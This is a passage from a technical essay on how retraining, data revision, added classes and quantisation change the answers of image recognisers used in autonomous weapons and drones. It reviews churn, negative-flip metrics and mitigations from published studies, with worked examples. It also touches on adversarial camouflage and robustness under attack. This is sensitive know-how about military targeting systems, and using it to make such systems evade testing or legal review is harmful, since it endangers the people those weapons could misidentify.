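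### Ambiguity and discrepancy

The disagreement rate describes one pair of models, but an underspecified training recipe can produce many. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures for the whole group. Both start with a baseline model h₀, normally the one a developer would install, and a tolerance ε. The competing models are all those whose error rate is at most ε above that of h₀.

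Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one competing model gives a different answer from h₀.

Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if a developer replaced h₀ with a single competing model.

A small example from Marx and colleagues shows that ambiguity can be twice the discrepancy. A dataset has four groups of 25 points, and four models each get a different group wrong, which gives each model 75 per cent accuracy. Any two models disagree on two groups, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. Every point belongs to a group on which some model disagrees with the baseline, so the ambiguity is 100 per cent.

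Discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, which is the earlier upper bound a + b with b equal to a + ε. For a recogniser with 95 per cent accuracy and a tolerance of half a percentage point, the limit is 10.5 per cent. Ambiguity has no such limit, because each competing model can add its own errors to the total.

Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for simple linear models that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. One model that was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best gave a different prediction for more than 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, the prediction depended on which of the competing models was used. These figures are exact, but they describe the training data.

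Nobody can check every competing neural network, but a team can train a sample and count the examples on which its models disagree. This count is a minimum, because models outside the sample may disagree on other examples. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models can serve as such a sample. On average, two of these models disagreed on 6.9 per cent of the 9,815 ordinary test examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 examples and all were wrong on 526. On the remaining 2,763, or 28 per cent, some models were right and others wrong, so the ambiguity is at least 28 per cent whichever model serves as the baseline.

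Someone replacing the model in a fleet of drones would care most about discrepancy, the upper limit on how many answers the switch can change. For the driver of a particular truck, ambiguity matters more, because it indicates how often the label depends on which model the manufacturer happened to keep. One possible safeguard is for the software to give no answer whenever a competing model disagrees. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that the ambiguity would then be the share of inputs left unanswered.

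The same work extends both measures to models that output scores by counting a conflict when a score changes by at least a chosen amount. For a weapon with a cut-off, it would make more sense to count a conflict only when a score crosses the cut-off, however small the change.

Developers often average the outputs of several models to reduce such conflicts. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, warns that averaging does not solve the underlying problem. It can help on stress tests, but where the models vary a lot, the average can do worse than the best single model. If three models rely on tracks and one relies on the barrel, the average will still depend mostly on tracks. He recommends specifying what a model must be able to do and testing for it.

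### The argument that the variation is mostly noise

Jordan argues that most of the variation in ordinary test scores is unrelated to the quality of the models. The evidence is a set of 60,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 using the same recipe but different seeds. Their accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent, with 1.4 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half to find out whether the best runs really were better. The quarter of runs with the highest scores on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second. A team that trains many times and keeps the highest-scoring model would therefore gain almost nothing on new images of the same kind.

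Whether a network mislabelled one image was almost independent of whether it mislabelled another. For example, 36.2 per cent of the networks labelled one image correctly and 60.7 per cent labelled another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97 per cent of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) would label both correctly. The actual figure was 21.83 per cent.

Independent coin flips would make the test score vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Real differences in accuracy between the models can account only for what is left over:

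√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 percentage points

Jordan's more exact estimate is 0.033 points, and for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet it is 0.034. For a recogniser with two possible answers, the standard deviation of the score is roughly √(error rate / 2n), where n is the number of test images. With an error rate of 5 per cent and 10,000 images, this is about 0.16 points, so a developer has no good reason to prefer the model from a second training run if it scores only 0.2 points higher.

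The results also suggest that hidden groups on which whole runs succeed or fail, like the one in the snow example, are very rare in a large, well-balanced collection of ordinary pictures. Suppose half of all runs label 90 per cent of snow-covered vehicles correctly and the other half 30 per cent. Then 45 per cent of runs would label both images in a given snow pair correctly, compared with 36 per cent if the errors were independent. The 50 snow images form 1,225 pairs, each with this excess of 9 percentage points. Among nearly 50 million pairs of CIFAR-10 test images, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by 2 points or more.

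This is a strong case for training once and not worrying about the seed if the only concern is average accuracy on familiar inputs. But the models are not interchangeable, since Jordan's networks disagreed on one image in twenty despite having almost the same true accuracy. If one model mistakes a tractor for a tank, another model's opposite mistake elsewhere doesn't help the driver.

### Inputs unlike the training data

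Jordan also tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on unfamiliar pictures, and there the argument no longer held. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection meant to resemble the original, but 0.179 points on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. With that much variation, the best and worst of 50 networks will differ on sketches by more than a point on average. Jordan says the cause of the larger variation is unknown.

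A quarter of a point is still small, and most software buyers would ignore it. The standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images is about ten times as large, and McCoy and colleagues' range of 66 points is far larger again. These differences probably depend on how much the unfamiliar inputs have in common. Sketches vary in many ways, so a model that does badly on some will do well on others. But the sentences with subject and object swapped all test the same rule, and a model that lacks it gets nearly all of them wrong.

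The second pattern is more worrying in a weapon. The first snowfall or a new type of steel cage changes the appearance of every vehicle in a region in much the same way. If the training data don't determine whether a model copes with that change, one version may recognise most of the affected vehicles and another very few.

How much accuracy varies between runs also depends on the model and the training settings. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each on a small language task. True accuracy varied by 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger, so the seed made a real difference to the larger model even on familiar inputs. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training step size raised the standard deviation of the test score only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, so a developer who watched only the scores could easily miss that the variance of true accuracy had grown about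 fivefold.

Randomly altering the training images seems to reduce variance between runs. Jordan tried leaving out the alterations and, separately, discarding 80 per cent of the training images. Both changes reduced accuracy to about 87.5 per cent, but leaving out the alterations produced 3.5 times as much variance between runs as discarding images did. This finding is useful to military developers with little footage, if it carries over to their images.

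Differences between models can also help a defender. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that a small, carefully chosen shift in the inputs could triple one model's error while barely affecting another trained with different random weights. An opponent who captured a drone and designed camouflage against its recogniser might therefore be less able to fool a second model trained the same way. The effect may be weaker in real networks.

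### Radar and drone images

All the seed experiments above used photographs, text or medical records. Published work on military vehicles often uses MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten vehicle types gathered by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports tests of recognisers on vehicles that were not in their training data. Models trained with images of a single T-72 tank were 93 per cent accurate on one T-72 in the test and only about 65 per cent accurate on two others. The usual results of around 95 per cent come from training and testing on the same individual vehicles.

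Those figures are averages over 100 training runs, because the researchers knew that single runs vary. An average of 65 per cent describes the training procedure well, but a weapon carries only one of the trained models. The average would be 65 per cent if every run reached that figure, but also if half reached 90 per cent and half reached 40. In the second case, a buyer would get a model far better or far worse than the average.

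On familiar data, models that match drone images seem to behave much as Jordan would predict. *STEAM* (2026) presents software that matches drone photographs to satellite images, which can help a drone work out where it is. Three runs with different seeds found the right satellite image for about 95 per cent of the photographs, and their scores differed by at most 0.25 points. When the software matched satellite images to drone photographs instead, the largest difference was 0.43 points. Three runs on a standard test can't show how the models would differ over unfamiliar terrain.

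Some of the civilian findings apply to military recognisers without further testing. The bounds on D are arithmetic, so they hold for any model that sorts inputs into classes. Training a network on radar or infrared images also involves the same random choices and amplifies small differences in the same way.

These percentages do not carry over to military models, where they could well be higher. If a training set contains only one T-72, a network cannot separate the features all T-72s share from the dents and fittings of that particular tank. Similarly, infrared footage that shows only vehicles with their engines running does not determine how a model will respond to a vehicle whose engine is cold.

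Developers could measure how much equally accurate models disagree using data they already have. MSTAR includes images taken at steeper and shallower angles and different versions of some vehicles. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes how researchers already use these as harder test conditions. In one condition, they train models on images taken at 17 degrees and test them on images taken at 15, 30 and 45. A developer could train 50 recognisers that differ only in their seed, report each one's accuracy at 45 degrees instead of the average, and count how often pairs of them disagree.

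## What retraining on revised data changes

The seed experiments kept the training data the same, but developers of a fielded weapon usually retrain because the data have to change, often because of something the enemy has done. In May 2025, lawyers and technical experts at a symposium on the law of future warfare discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy West Point, describes the response as a software update and argues that such updates may have to reach the field within hours. The lawyers wanted to know when such an update needs a new legal review.

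If the weapon's model is frozen, the update would normally contain a new model, retrained with added pictures of tanks with tyres on them. The new model will probably recognise more of these tanks, but it will also give different answers on some pictures without tyres.

### What the tyre pictures can change

The effect on new cases depends on what the added pictures have in common. If every tyre in the training set is on a tank, the network can lower its loss by treating tyres as a sign of a tank. Farmers use old tyres to weigh down the plastic sheets over their silage, so the retrained model might classify a long heap of silage as a tank where the old model did not. Adding pictures of tyres without tanks would make this shortcut less likely, but the people assembling the training set would have to think of collecting them.

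Other answers change because the old score was close to the cut-off. Retraining can push the score for a tank behind a hedge below the cut-off, even though nobody changed the pictures of hedges. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied what happens when developers replace one image recogniser with another. Images that the old model got right and the new one got wrong tended to have high estimated uncertainty. But many other images were just as uncertain and did not change, so a developer can't tell from a list of uncertain images which ones the new model will start getting wrong.

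Some changes have no evident connection to tyres or to the cut-off. One cause is that all pictures share the same weights, so a training step that lowers the average loss of a batch can raise the loss of a particular picture. Let g be the gradient of the average loss (the list of its slopes ∂L/∂w) and gᵢ the gradient of picture i's own loss. A step of size η changes picture i's loss by about

−η × (g · gᵢ)

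where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the result is negative, the step makes picture i worse. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, measured this in a small network learning to read house numbers. Late in training, many pictures still had gradients that pointed against the average.

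They then calculated training steps that would not raise the loss on any picture, which is feasible only for a tiny dataset (they used 1,000 pictures). This kept many pictures, but not all, from going from right to wrong. A picture can go from right to wrong even while its loss falls, because the usual loss depends only on the score of the correct class. For example, the scores for a picture of a tank might change from 0.40 for "tank", 0.38 for "truck" and 0.22 for "other" to 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13. The loss falls because the score for "tank" has risen, but the answer is now "truck".

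### Gains and losses behind one score

A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. In a test set of N inputs,

negative flip rate = (number of negative flips) / N

A positive flip is the reverse, and the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate.

Suppose retraining raises a model's accuracy on 10,000 images from 94 to 96 per cent. The old model got 9,400 right. If the new model gets 300 of these wrong but 500 of the other 600 right, its total is 9,400 − 300 + 500 = 9,600. The total would be the same if it got none of the 9,400 wrong and 200 of the 600 right, or 400 of the 9,400 wrong and all 600 right.

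Churn is the rate at which an old model and its replacement disagree. It includes changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as well as inputs on which the two models give different wrong answers. In the example, churn is at least 8 per cent, four times the change in accuracy.

If the two models' errors were unrelated, the expected negative flip rate in the example would be the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate, 0.94 × 0.04 = 3.76 per cent, or 376 images. Yan and colleagues divide the observed rate by this expected rate to compare updates with different accuracies. Where they used no remedy, the ratio was between 19 and 42 per cent, because models trained on overlapping data tend to fail on the same difficult pictures. At those ratios, the example would have roughly 70 to 160 losses, so 300 would be unusually bad, even though accuracy would still improve by two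 points.

Even a much more accurate model can make mistakes that the old one didn't. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with the far more accurate 152-layer ResNet, about 3 per cent of the test images went from being classified correctly to being classified incorrectly.

### Added images

Yan and colleagues tested the effect of more data by training one network on half of the ImageNet pictures in each class and another on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.58 per cent with half the pictures to 23.65 per cent with all of them. Of the 50,000 test images, the second network correctly classified about 4,450 that the first had got wrong, but misclassified about 2,000 that the first had got right, a negative flip rate of 3.98 per cent.

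The pictures added in this experiment were of the same kind as the old ones. Adam and colleagues call this the standard assumption in research on churn, and they follow it so that only the update can explain the flips. The developers add pictures of tanks with tyres because the old collection had nothing like them. That breaks the assumption, so published flip rates are at best a rough guide to such an update.

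### Corrected labels

Developers can change the data by relabelling existing images. Suppose they change the label for pickups with a machine gun in the back from "civilian" to "military". Retraining on the corrected labels raises the "military" scores of armed pickups, and may also raise those of pickups carrying pipes or ladders, which look much the same from above.

Correcting the test labels also changes what counts as a flip. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 test images show armed pickups, which were labeled civilian and are now labeled military. The old model classifies 180 of them as civilian, and the new one classifies all 200 as military. The new model has 180 negative flips when scored with the old labels, but those same answers count as gains with the corrected labels. The old model's accuracy also falls by 1.6 percentage points when the labels change (180 answers become wrong and 20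 become right), although its weights haven't changed. For a fair comparison, a team has to score both models with the corrected labels.

### New classes

Adding a class can change the answers for old classes even if the network's response to them stays exactly the same. Many recognisers turn raw scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and dividing by the total. If a picture has a raw score of 3 for "tank" and 1 for "truck", the share for "tank" is

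e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 20.1 / 22.8 ≈ 0.88

If the developers add the class "infantry fighting vehicle" and the picture gets a raw score of 2 for it, the share for "tank" falls to 20.1 / 30.2 ≈ 0.67. This is below a cut-off of 0.70, so a drone using that cut-off no longer detects this tank.

Training on the new class also changes the network itself. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained networks on half the classes of a dataset and then trained new ones on all the classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the error rate on the old classes rose from 33.27 to 40.40 per cent, and the negative flip rate was 14.04 per cent. On ImageNet, the error rate on the old classes rose from 25.55 to 28.40 per cent, with 9.15 per cent negative flips. In a smaller demonstration, the new class "dog" interfered with the old class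 "cat". A developer who adds infantry fighting vehicles should therefore expect problems with similar classes, such as tanks, before problems with dissimilar ones, such as bicycles.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

When a team has only hours to respond to the tyres, the quickest method is to train the weights already on the drone a little further on the new pictures alone. Retraining that starts from old weights is called fine-tuning. If the batches contain only the new pictures, the loss doesn't penalise mistakes on trucks or howitzers, and the weights needed to recognise them drift. Researchers have studied severe cases of this, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s.

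Developers can protect against this by mixing the old pictures back in, if they still have them. This keeps average accuracy from collapsing, but the new program can still get individual cases wrong that the old one got right. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues trained programs to sort short texts, such as questions to a bank, into categories, then added more texts of the same kind. When they started again from the original general-purpose language network, the new programs got wrong between 3.0 and 3.4 per cent of the test texts that the old programs had, as a share of the whole test set, sorted correctly. When they fine-tuned the old program on old and new texts together, these losses were between 1.6 and 2.8 per cent, at about the same accuracy.

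The image experiment with doubled data gave a less favourable result. Fine-tuning from the old weights lowered the negative flip rate from 3.98 to 3.28 per cent but raised the error rate from 23.65 to 24.92 per cent. The network stayed closer to its predecessor and learned less from the added pictures.

When training stops also matters. Adam and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only about 15,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures stayed correctly classified after a network first got them right. Its answers for the rest were unstable, even though it kept training on all the pictures.

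### Retraining on the old data as a control

A new seed alone changes some answers, so a team that wants to measure the effect of the tyre pictures has to train both with and without them. It could do ten runs on the old data and ten on the revised data, using a different seed for each run and keeping the network, settings, software and hardware the same.

For each test image, the team then calculates the share of correct answers, p, from the runs on the old data and the corresponding share, r, from the runs on the revised data. If the runs are independent, replacing a model trained on the old data with one trained on the revised data produces an average of p × (1 − r) negative flips on that image. Retraining on the old data produces an average of p × (1 − p).

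An invented example shows how the 500 gains and 300 losses could arise:

| Kind of image | Number | p | r | Expected gains | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 8,300 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 1,250 | 80% | 80% | 200 | 200 |
| Helped by the new data | 300 | 0% | 100% | 300 | 0 |
| Harmed by the new data | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Always wrong | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
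| Total | 10,000 | 94% | 96% | 500 | 300 |

Retraining on the old data alone would produce 200 gains and 200 losses, all among the uncertain images. The new data therefore explain 100 of the 300 losses. The team can look through those 100 images for something they share, such as snow or a particular camera, and collect more pictures of it. It would be a waste of time to do the same with the other 200, because another seed would produce a different 200. (Real images don't sort themselves this neatly, and many will move from, say, 90 to 70 per cent.)

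Two runs of each kind would not be enough. An uncertain image has a 0.8² × 0.2² ≈ 2.6 per cent chance of being right in both old runs and wrong in both new ones, so about 32 of the 1,250 would appear to be losses caused by the new data. With ten runs of each kind, almost none would. Whether the loss would also appear on images outside the test set is a separate statistical question.

The control has to match the update in everything except the data. Yan and colleagues found a negative flip rate of 6.44 per cent when they trained a network twice on the same ImageNet data, and 3.98 per cent when they doubled the data. But the first pair of networks had 12 million weights each and the second had 25 million, so we cannot tell from these figures whether adding images causes fewer flips than retraining on the same ones.

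To learn whether tyres in particular caused the damage, a team needs another set of runs in which it adds the same number of ordinary tank pictures. Without them, it cannot tell the effect of tyres from the effect of having more tanks in the collection.

### Predicting which answers will change

Control runs can also give warning of possible changes before the new data exist. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) tested this on three tabular datasets, including credit and mortgage data. Using the old data, they trained several models that performed about equally well and marked every test example on which any two disagreed. They then simulated large updates, in which the old model had been trained on half the training data, and small ones, in which it had been trained on 95 per cent.

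The method had already marked 73 to 91 per cent of the examples whose answer changed after a small update, and 44 to 68 per cent after a large one. With ordinary networks, the marked examples made up only about 2 to 5 per cent of the test set, so the overlap is far greater than chance would give. If image recognisers behave like these networks, a developer who sends the marked images to a human reviewer would catch most of the changes from a minor revision of the data and perhaps half of those from a major one. The method can flag an object such as a heap of silage only if the test set includes an image of one.

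The developer also cannot avoid churn by picking a different seed for the old model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that two models drawn at random from the same recipe have the same expected churn against any given replacement. This follows almost directly from the fact that both models are drawn in the same way.

They also derive an upper limit on expected churn. Take any old model whose error is within ε of the best for the old data, and any new model within ε of the best for the new data. The limit is

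β√(πn) / γ + 2ε

Here n is the number of training examples, and β is the most that replacing one training example can change any score. The churn is smoothed, so scores within γ of the cut-off count only in part. With n = 10,000, β = 0.0001, γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.005, the limit is about 9.9 per cent. Raising β to 0.01 puts the limit far above 100 per cent, which makes it useless.

Ordinary neural networks probably fall under the second case, since changing one bit of one starting weight changed a tenth of the answers in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. The derivation also assumes that the order of the training examples doesn't matter, but it does matter for these networks.

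### Imitating the old model where it was right

Developers have tried to reduce negative flips since at least 2016, and most of the early results come from older networks. The simplest method gives extra weight in training to the pictures the old model got right. Yan and colleagues found that this lowered the negative flip rate only from 6.44 to 5.72 per cent on ImageNet. On iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant photographs, it raised the rate from 7.77 to 11.07 per cent.

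Their own method, focal distillation, makes the new model copy the old model's scores. The developers run the old model on every training picture and record its raw scores and whether its answer was right. While the new model trains, the procedure adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for each picture:

penalty = (α + β × c) × ½ × (squared differences between the two models' raw scores, added up)

Here c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α and β are settings (this β is unrelated to the one in the churn limit). With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for differing from the old model is six times as large where the old model was right. If the old model's raw scores were 4 and 1 and the new model's are 3 and 2, the penalty is 6 × ½ × (1 + 1) = 6 where the old model was right and 1 × ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 where it was wrong.

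For the network trained twice on the same data, this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Copying all scores equally (β = 0) gave a negative flip rate of 3.90 per cent. Copying only the old model's correct answers (α = 0, β = 1) gave 5.25 per cent, apparently because the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour as a whole before it can reproduce those answers. With β = 20, there were more flips than without the method.

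Focal distillation prevents fewer negative flips when the training data change. It removed 64 per cent of them when the data stayed the same, but only 28 per cent after the number of pictures doubled. With the doubled data, the error rate was 24.77 per cent with distillation, compared with 23.65 per cent without it, so distillation lost more than a fifth of the accuracy gained from the added pictures. After the number of classes doubled, the best version removed only 12 per cent of the flips.

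The method can also preserve old errors. The old model gives tanks with tyres a low score, and because α is not zero, the penalty pulls the new model towards that score while the ordinary loss pulls it away. If the developers correct the labels but still use the old ones to decide where the old model was right, the penalty is strongest on the mistakes they wanted to remove.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained networks. This cancels part of the variation between runs, so two ensembles differ less than two single networks. Yan and colleagues used 16 networks in each of the old and new ensembles, which reduced the negative flip rate to 1.70 per cent and the error rate to 26 per cent. The 16 networks have 187 million weights, compared with 12 million for a single network, and a small drone would have to run all 16 on every frame.

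The benefit of adding networks to an ensemble shrinks as the ensemble grows. On a set of face photographs, Adam and colleagues found a negative flip rate of 12.5 per cent for single networks, 5.5 per cent for ensembles of 7 and 5.0 per cent for ensembles of 15. The method also needs the old model to be an ensemble, so a manufacturer that has already fielded a single network is too late to get the full benefit.

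Developers can train one network to imitate the average output of an ensemble, so that the extra computation happens at the training centre instead of on the drone. Ricci and colleagues did this on ImageNet after doubling the number of classes, using an ensemble of eight new networks and the old one. The negative flip rate was 7.61 per cent instead of 9.15 per cent.

### Averaging the old and new weights

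Schumann and colleagues fine-tune the old model on the old and new data together and then mix the two sets of weights. With a share s for the old model,

mixed weight = s × old weight + (1 − s) × new weight

If a weight was 0.30 and is now 0.50, setting s to 0.4 gives 0.42. The developers try several values of s on held-back examples and keep one that leaves the model as accurate as a fully retrained one.

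Mixing two models works only if they lie in the same valley of the loss. In one of the experiments, the fine-tuned model stayed in the old model's valley. A model trained afresh from the general-purpose network ended three times as far from the old model, and mixtures of those two performed badly.

When the new texts were of the same kind as the old, the mixed models were about as accurate as fully retrained ones and had negative flip rates of 0.8 to 1.5 per cent, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 per cent for full retraining. The mixed model runs as fast as either original. Developers can also choose a new s in minutes without retraining, which helps when an update is due the same day. Averaging 16 fine-tuned models before mixing in the old one lowered the negative flip rate to between 0.6 and 0.9 per cent, but took 16 times as much training.

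The mixture worked less well when the new data added classes. It reduced negative flips at the target accuracy on only one of three datasets. On another it had as many negative flips as full retraining, and on the third it had fewer but was clearly less accurate. The old weights contain nothing about a class that the old model never saw, so a large s erases what the new model learned about it. The same may happen with tanks with tyres. They belong to an old class, but the old model misses them, and every increase in s moves the mixture back towards that model. The experiments also used very small datasets, with at most 1,500 training texts, and no images.

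### Running both models

Another approach is to keep the old model on board alongside the new one. In the simplest version by Adam and colleagues, the software keeps the old model's answer unless the new model's has a higher confidence score. A negative flip then remains only if the new model is wrong and more confident than the old one. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.45 to 2.53 per cent.

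A stricter rule also compares each model's average confidence over the course of its training, and uses the new answer only if the new model scores higher on both comparisons. This gave 2.02 per cent. In a third version, a small additional network learns to combine the two sets of scores and is trained partly to imitate the old model. This gave 0.63 per cent, equivalent to 63 losses in 10,000 images. All three were at least as accurate as the new model alone.

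The drone has to do twice as much calculation for every frame. The stricter rule also blocks some improvements because it falls back on the old answer more often.

Adam and colleagues prove that choosing the more confident model's answer does not reduce accuracy if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90 per cent of the time. An enemy's new trick can make the old model's scores unreliable. If the old model labels a tank covered in tyres as scrap with a score of 0.97, and the new model labels it as a tank with a score of 0.90, the software will choose scrap and repeat the mistake the update was meant to correct.

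### Keeping a margin around the old classes

Ricci and colleagues designed their method for new classes. It starts from the margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score of any other class. A picture of a tank with raw scores of 5 for "tank" and 2 for "truck" has a margin of 3. If the developers add "infantry fighting vehicle" and the picture scores 4 for it, the margin shrinks to 1, and a much smaller disturbance can change the answer.

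During training, the method adds a fixed bonus k to the raw scores of all new classes. With k = 1.5, the infantry fighting vehicle's score in the example rises to 5.5, which is higher than the tank's. Training then has to raise the tank's score or lower the infantry fighting vehicle's until the tank's is higher even with the bonus. After training, the developers remove the bonus, and the old classes keep the extra margin.

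The bonus makes the new classes too easy during training, so the network learns them badly. To correct this, Ricci and colleagues train it to imitate both the old model and an ordinary new model trained on all the classes, whenever those models are right. The table gives their ImageNet results after the number of classes doubled. The old model's error rate on the old classes was 25.55 per cent.

| Method | Negative flip rate | Error rate, old classes | Error rate, all classes |
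|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 9.15% | 28.40% | 32.88% |
| Focal distillation | 8.09% | 27.73% | 32.69% |
| Imitating an ensemble | 7.61% | 27.28% | 32.13% |
| Margin preservation | 6.09% | 24.68% | 32.76% |

Margin preservation removed a third of the flips without raising the overall error rate. On CIFAR-100 it also removed about a third, cutting the flip rate from 14.04 to 9.26 per cent. It cut the flip rate from 7.08 to 3.26 per cent in a more modern network, a vision transformer in which the researchers retrained only the last layer.

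The method requires a second full training run for the ordinary new model and a search for a good k, which was 4 for CIFAR-100 and 1.5 for ImageNet. The classifications of 6 per cent of the test images still changed from right to wrong. The method has no obvious use in the tyre scenario unless the developers make "tank with tyres" a separate class.

### Robustness can fall while accuracy rises

A tank might score 0.95 with the old model and 0.70 with the new one. Both scores are above the detection cut-off of 0.60, so the tank is not a negative flip. But if a painted pattern lowers both scores by 0.20, the old model still detects the tank and the new one misses it.

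Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, limit how much an attacker may alter each pixel of an image and search for the most damaging alteration against the old and new models separately. They call it a robustness negative flip when the search finds an alteration that fools the new model but none that fools the old one.

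One study compared seven published CIFAR-10 networks that their developers had hardened against adversarial attacks, treating one as the old model and another as its replacement. Even when the replacement had better average accuracy and robustness, it could misclassify images that the old model had classified correctly (negative accuracy flips) or fail under attack on images where the old model had held up (negative robustness flips). Very few images were both kinds of flip, so a team that tests only unaltered images would miss nearly all the robustness flips.

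Focal distillation was not designed to prevent these losses. Angioni and colleagues extend it by attacking the pictures during training and making the new model copy the old one wherever the old one resisted the attack. Their method reduced both kinds of flip, but developers must compute an attack on every training picture in every pass.

Requiring a model to keep losses low provably does not slow learning in the long run. The gap between the trained model and the best model that meets the requirement still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training pictures, so four times as many pictures halve the gap. The proof assumes that the pictures the model sees in use come from the same source as the training pictures, which is no longer true once an enemy starts putting tyres on tanks.

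## Behaviour changes when the trained weights stay the same

Developers can change what a weapon does without retraining its model. They can round the trained weights to fewer digits, run the model on another chip or through another compiler, change the camera or the code that prepares its images for the model, or change what the software does with the model's scores. After any of these changes, the manufacturer could truthfully say it had not retrained the model.

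### Rounding one weight

Quantisation is the rounding step in converting a model for a drone's computer, usually to 8-bit whole numbers. Take a layer whose weights lie between −1.27 and 1.27. Eight bits are enough for the whole numbers from −127 to 127, so the engineers choose a step, called the scale, of 1.27 / 127 = 0.01. For a weight of 0.314 the conversion gives

0.314 / 0.01 = 31.4, rounded to 31

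and the chip then calculates with 31 × 0.01 = 0.31. Suppose the network multiplies this weight by 2 and the other terms in the sum come to −0.022. The score falls from 0.628 − 0.022 = 0.606 to 0.620 − 0.022 = 0.598. With a cut-off of 0.60, the drone detected this vehicle before the conversion and misses it afterwards. (A real network rounds millions of weights, and many of the errors cancel.)

The largest weight sets the scale. If one weight in the layer were 12.7, the scale would be 0.1, and every weight between −0.05 and 0.05 would become zero.

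The chip usually rounds the intermediate results as well, and their range depends on the image. Engineers often estimate this range by running a few hundred sample images through the network, a step called calibration. *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) shows that the choice of ranges can substantially affect accuracy on a Jetson Orin NX, a relative of the minicomputer that investigators found in the Russian drones. A classifier that was 94.5 per cent accurate in 32 bits scored 94.0 per cent in 8 bits when the developers set the ranges by hand, but 75.0 per cent when an automatic method set them.

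A badly chosen scale can disable a detector. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a detector that returned no detections after quantisation because its output combined box coordinates and scores in one block of numbers with a single scale. If the coordinates run up to 640 and the scores only up to 1, each of the 256 steps is 2.5 wide and every score rounds to zero. Any test would reveal that failure, but many changes can go unnoticed when a conversion leaves accuracy intact.

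### Changed answers behind the same accuracy

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with their quantised copies on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 per cent, yet up to 13.6 per cent of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This figure excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, so the total share of answers that changed was higher.

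The gains nearly match the losses, which seems odd because a multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between a model's two highest-scoring options. Rounding is most likely to swap them when the gap is small, and the gap tends to be smaller on questions the model originally got wrong. In a 4-bit copy of one large model, 5.0 per cent of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 of its 400 wrong ones. If 22 of those 53 became right, the score would fall only from 600 to 592.

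Image recognisers behave in much the same way. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, put trained models through four converters, the programs that prepare a model for a phone, a server or an onboard computer. On 7,854 photographs, one 8-bit version of ResNet-50 corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Its accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points, while 4.07 per cent of its answers changed. In a typical case from another converter, the answer for one dog changed from golden retriever to cocker spaniel. The original model had scored the two breeds 0.14 and 0.12, and the converted model scored them 0.12 and 0.16.

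Repeating the conversion with a different set of 256 calibration images produced a model whose output differed from the first model's on 3.44 per cent of the photographs. A manufacturer therefore needs the original calibration images as well as the original weights to reproduce a converted model.

The results were much worse for MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two compact networks that would suit a small drone. The table gives Rane's 8-bit results for two of the converters, Google's LiteRT and Nvidia's TensorRT.

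| Network | Converter | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 |
| MobileNetV3 | LiteRT | 10.68% | −2.76 |
| MobileNetV3 | TensorRT | 73.07% | −55.35 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | LiteRT | 17.44% | −9.60 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

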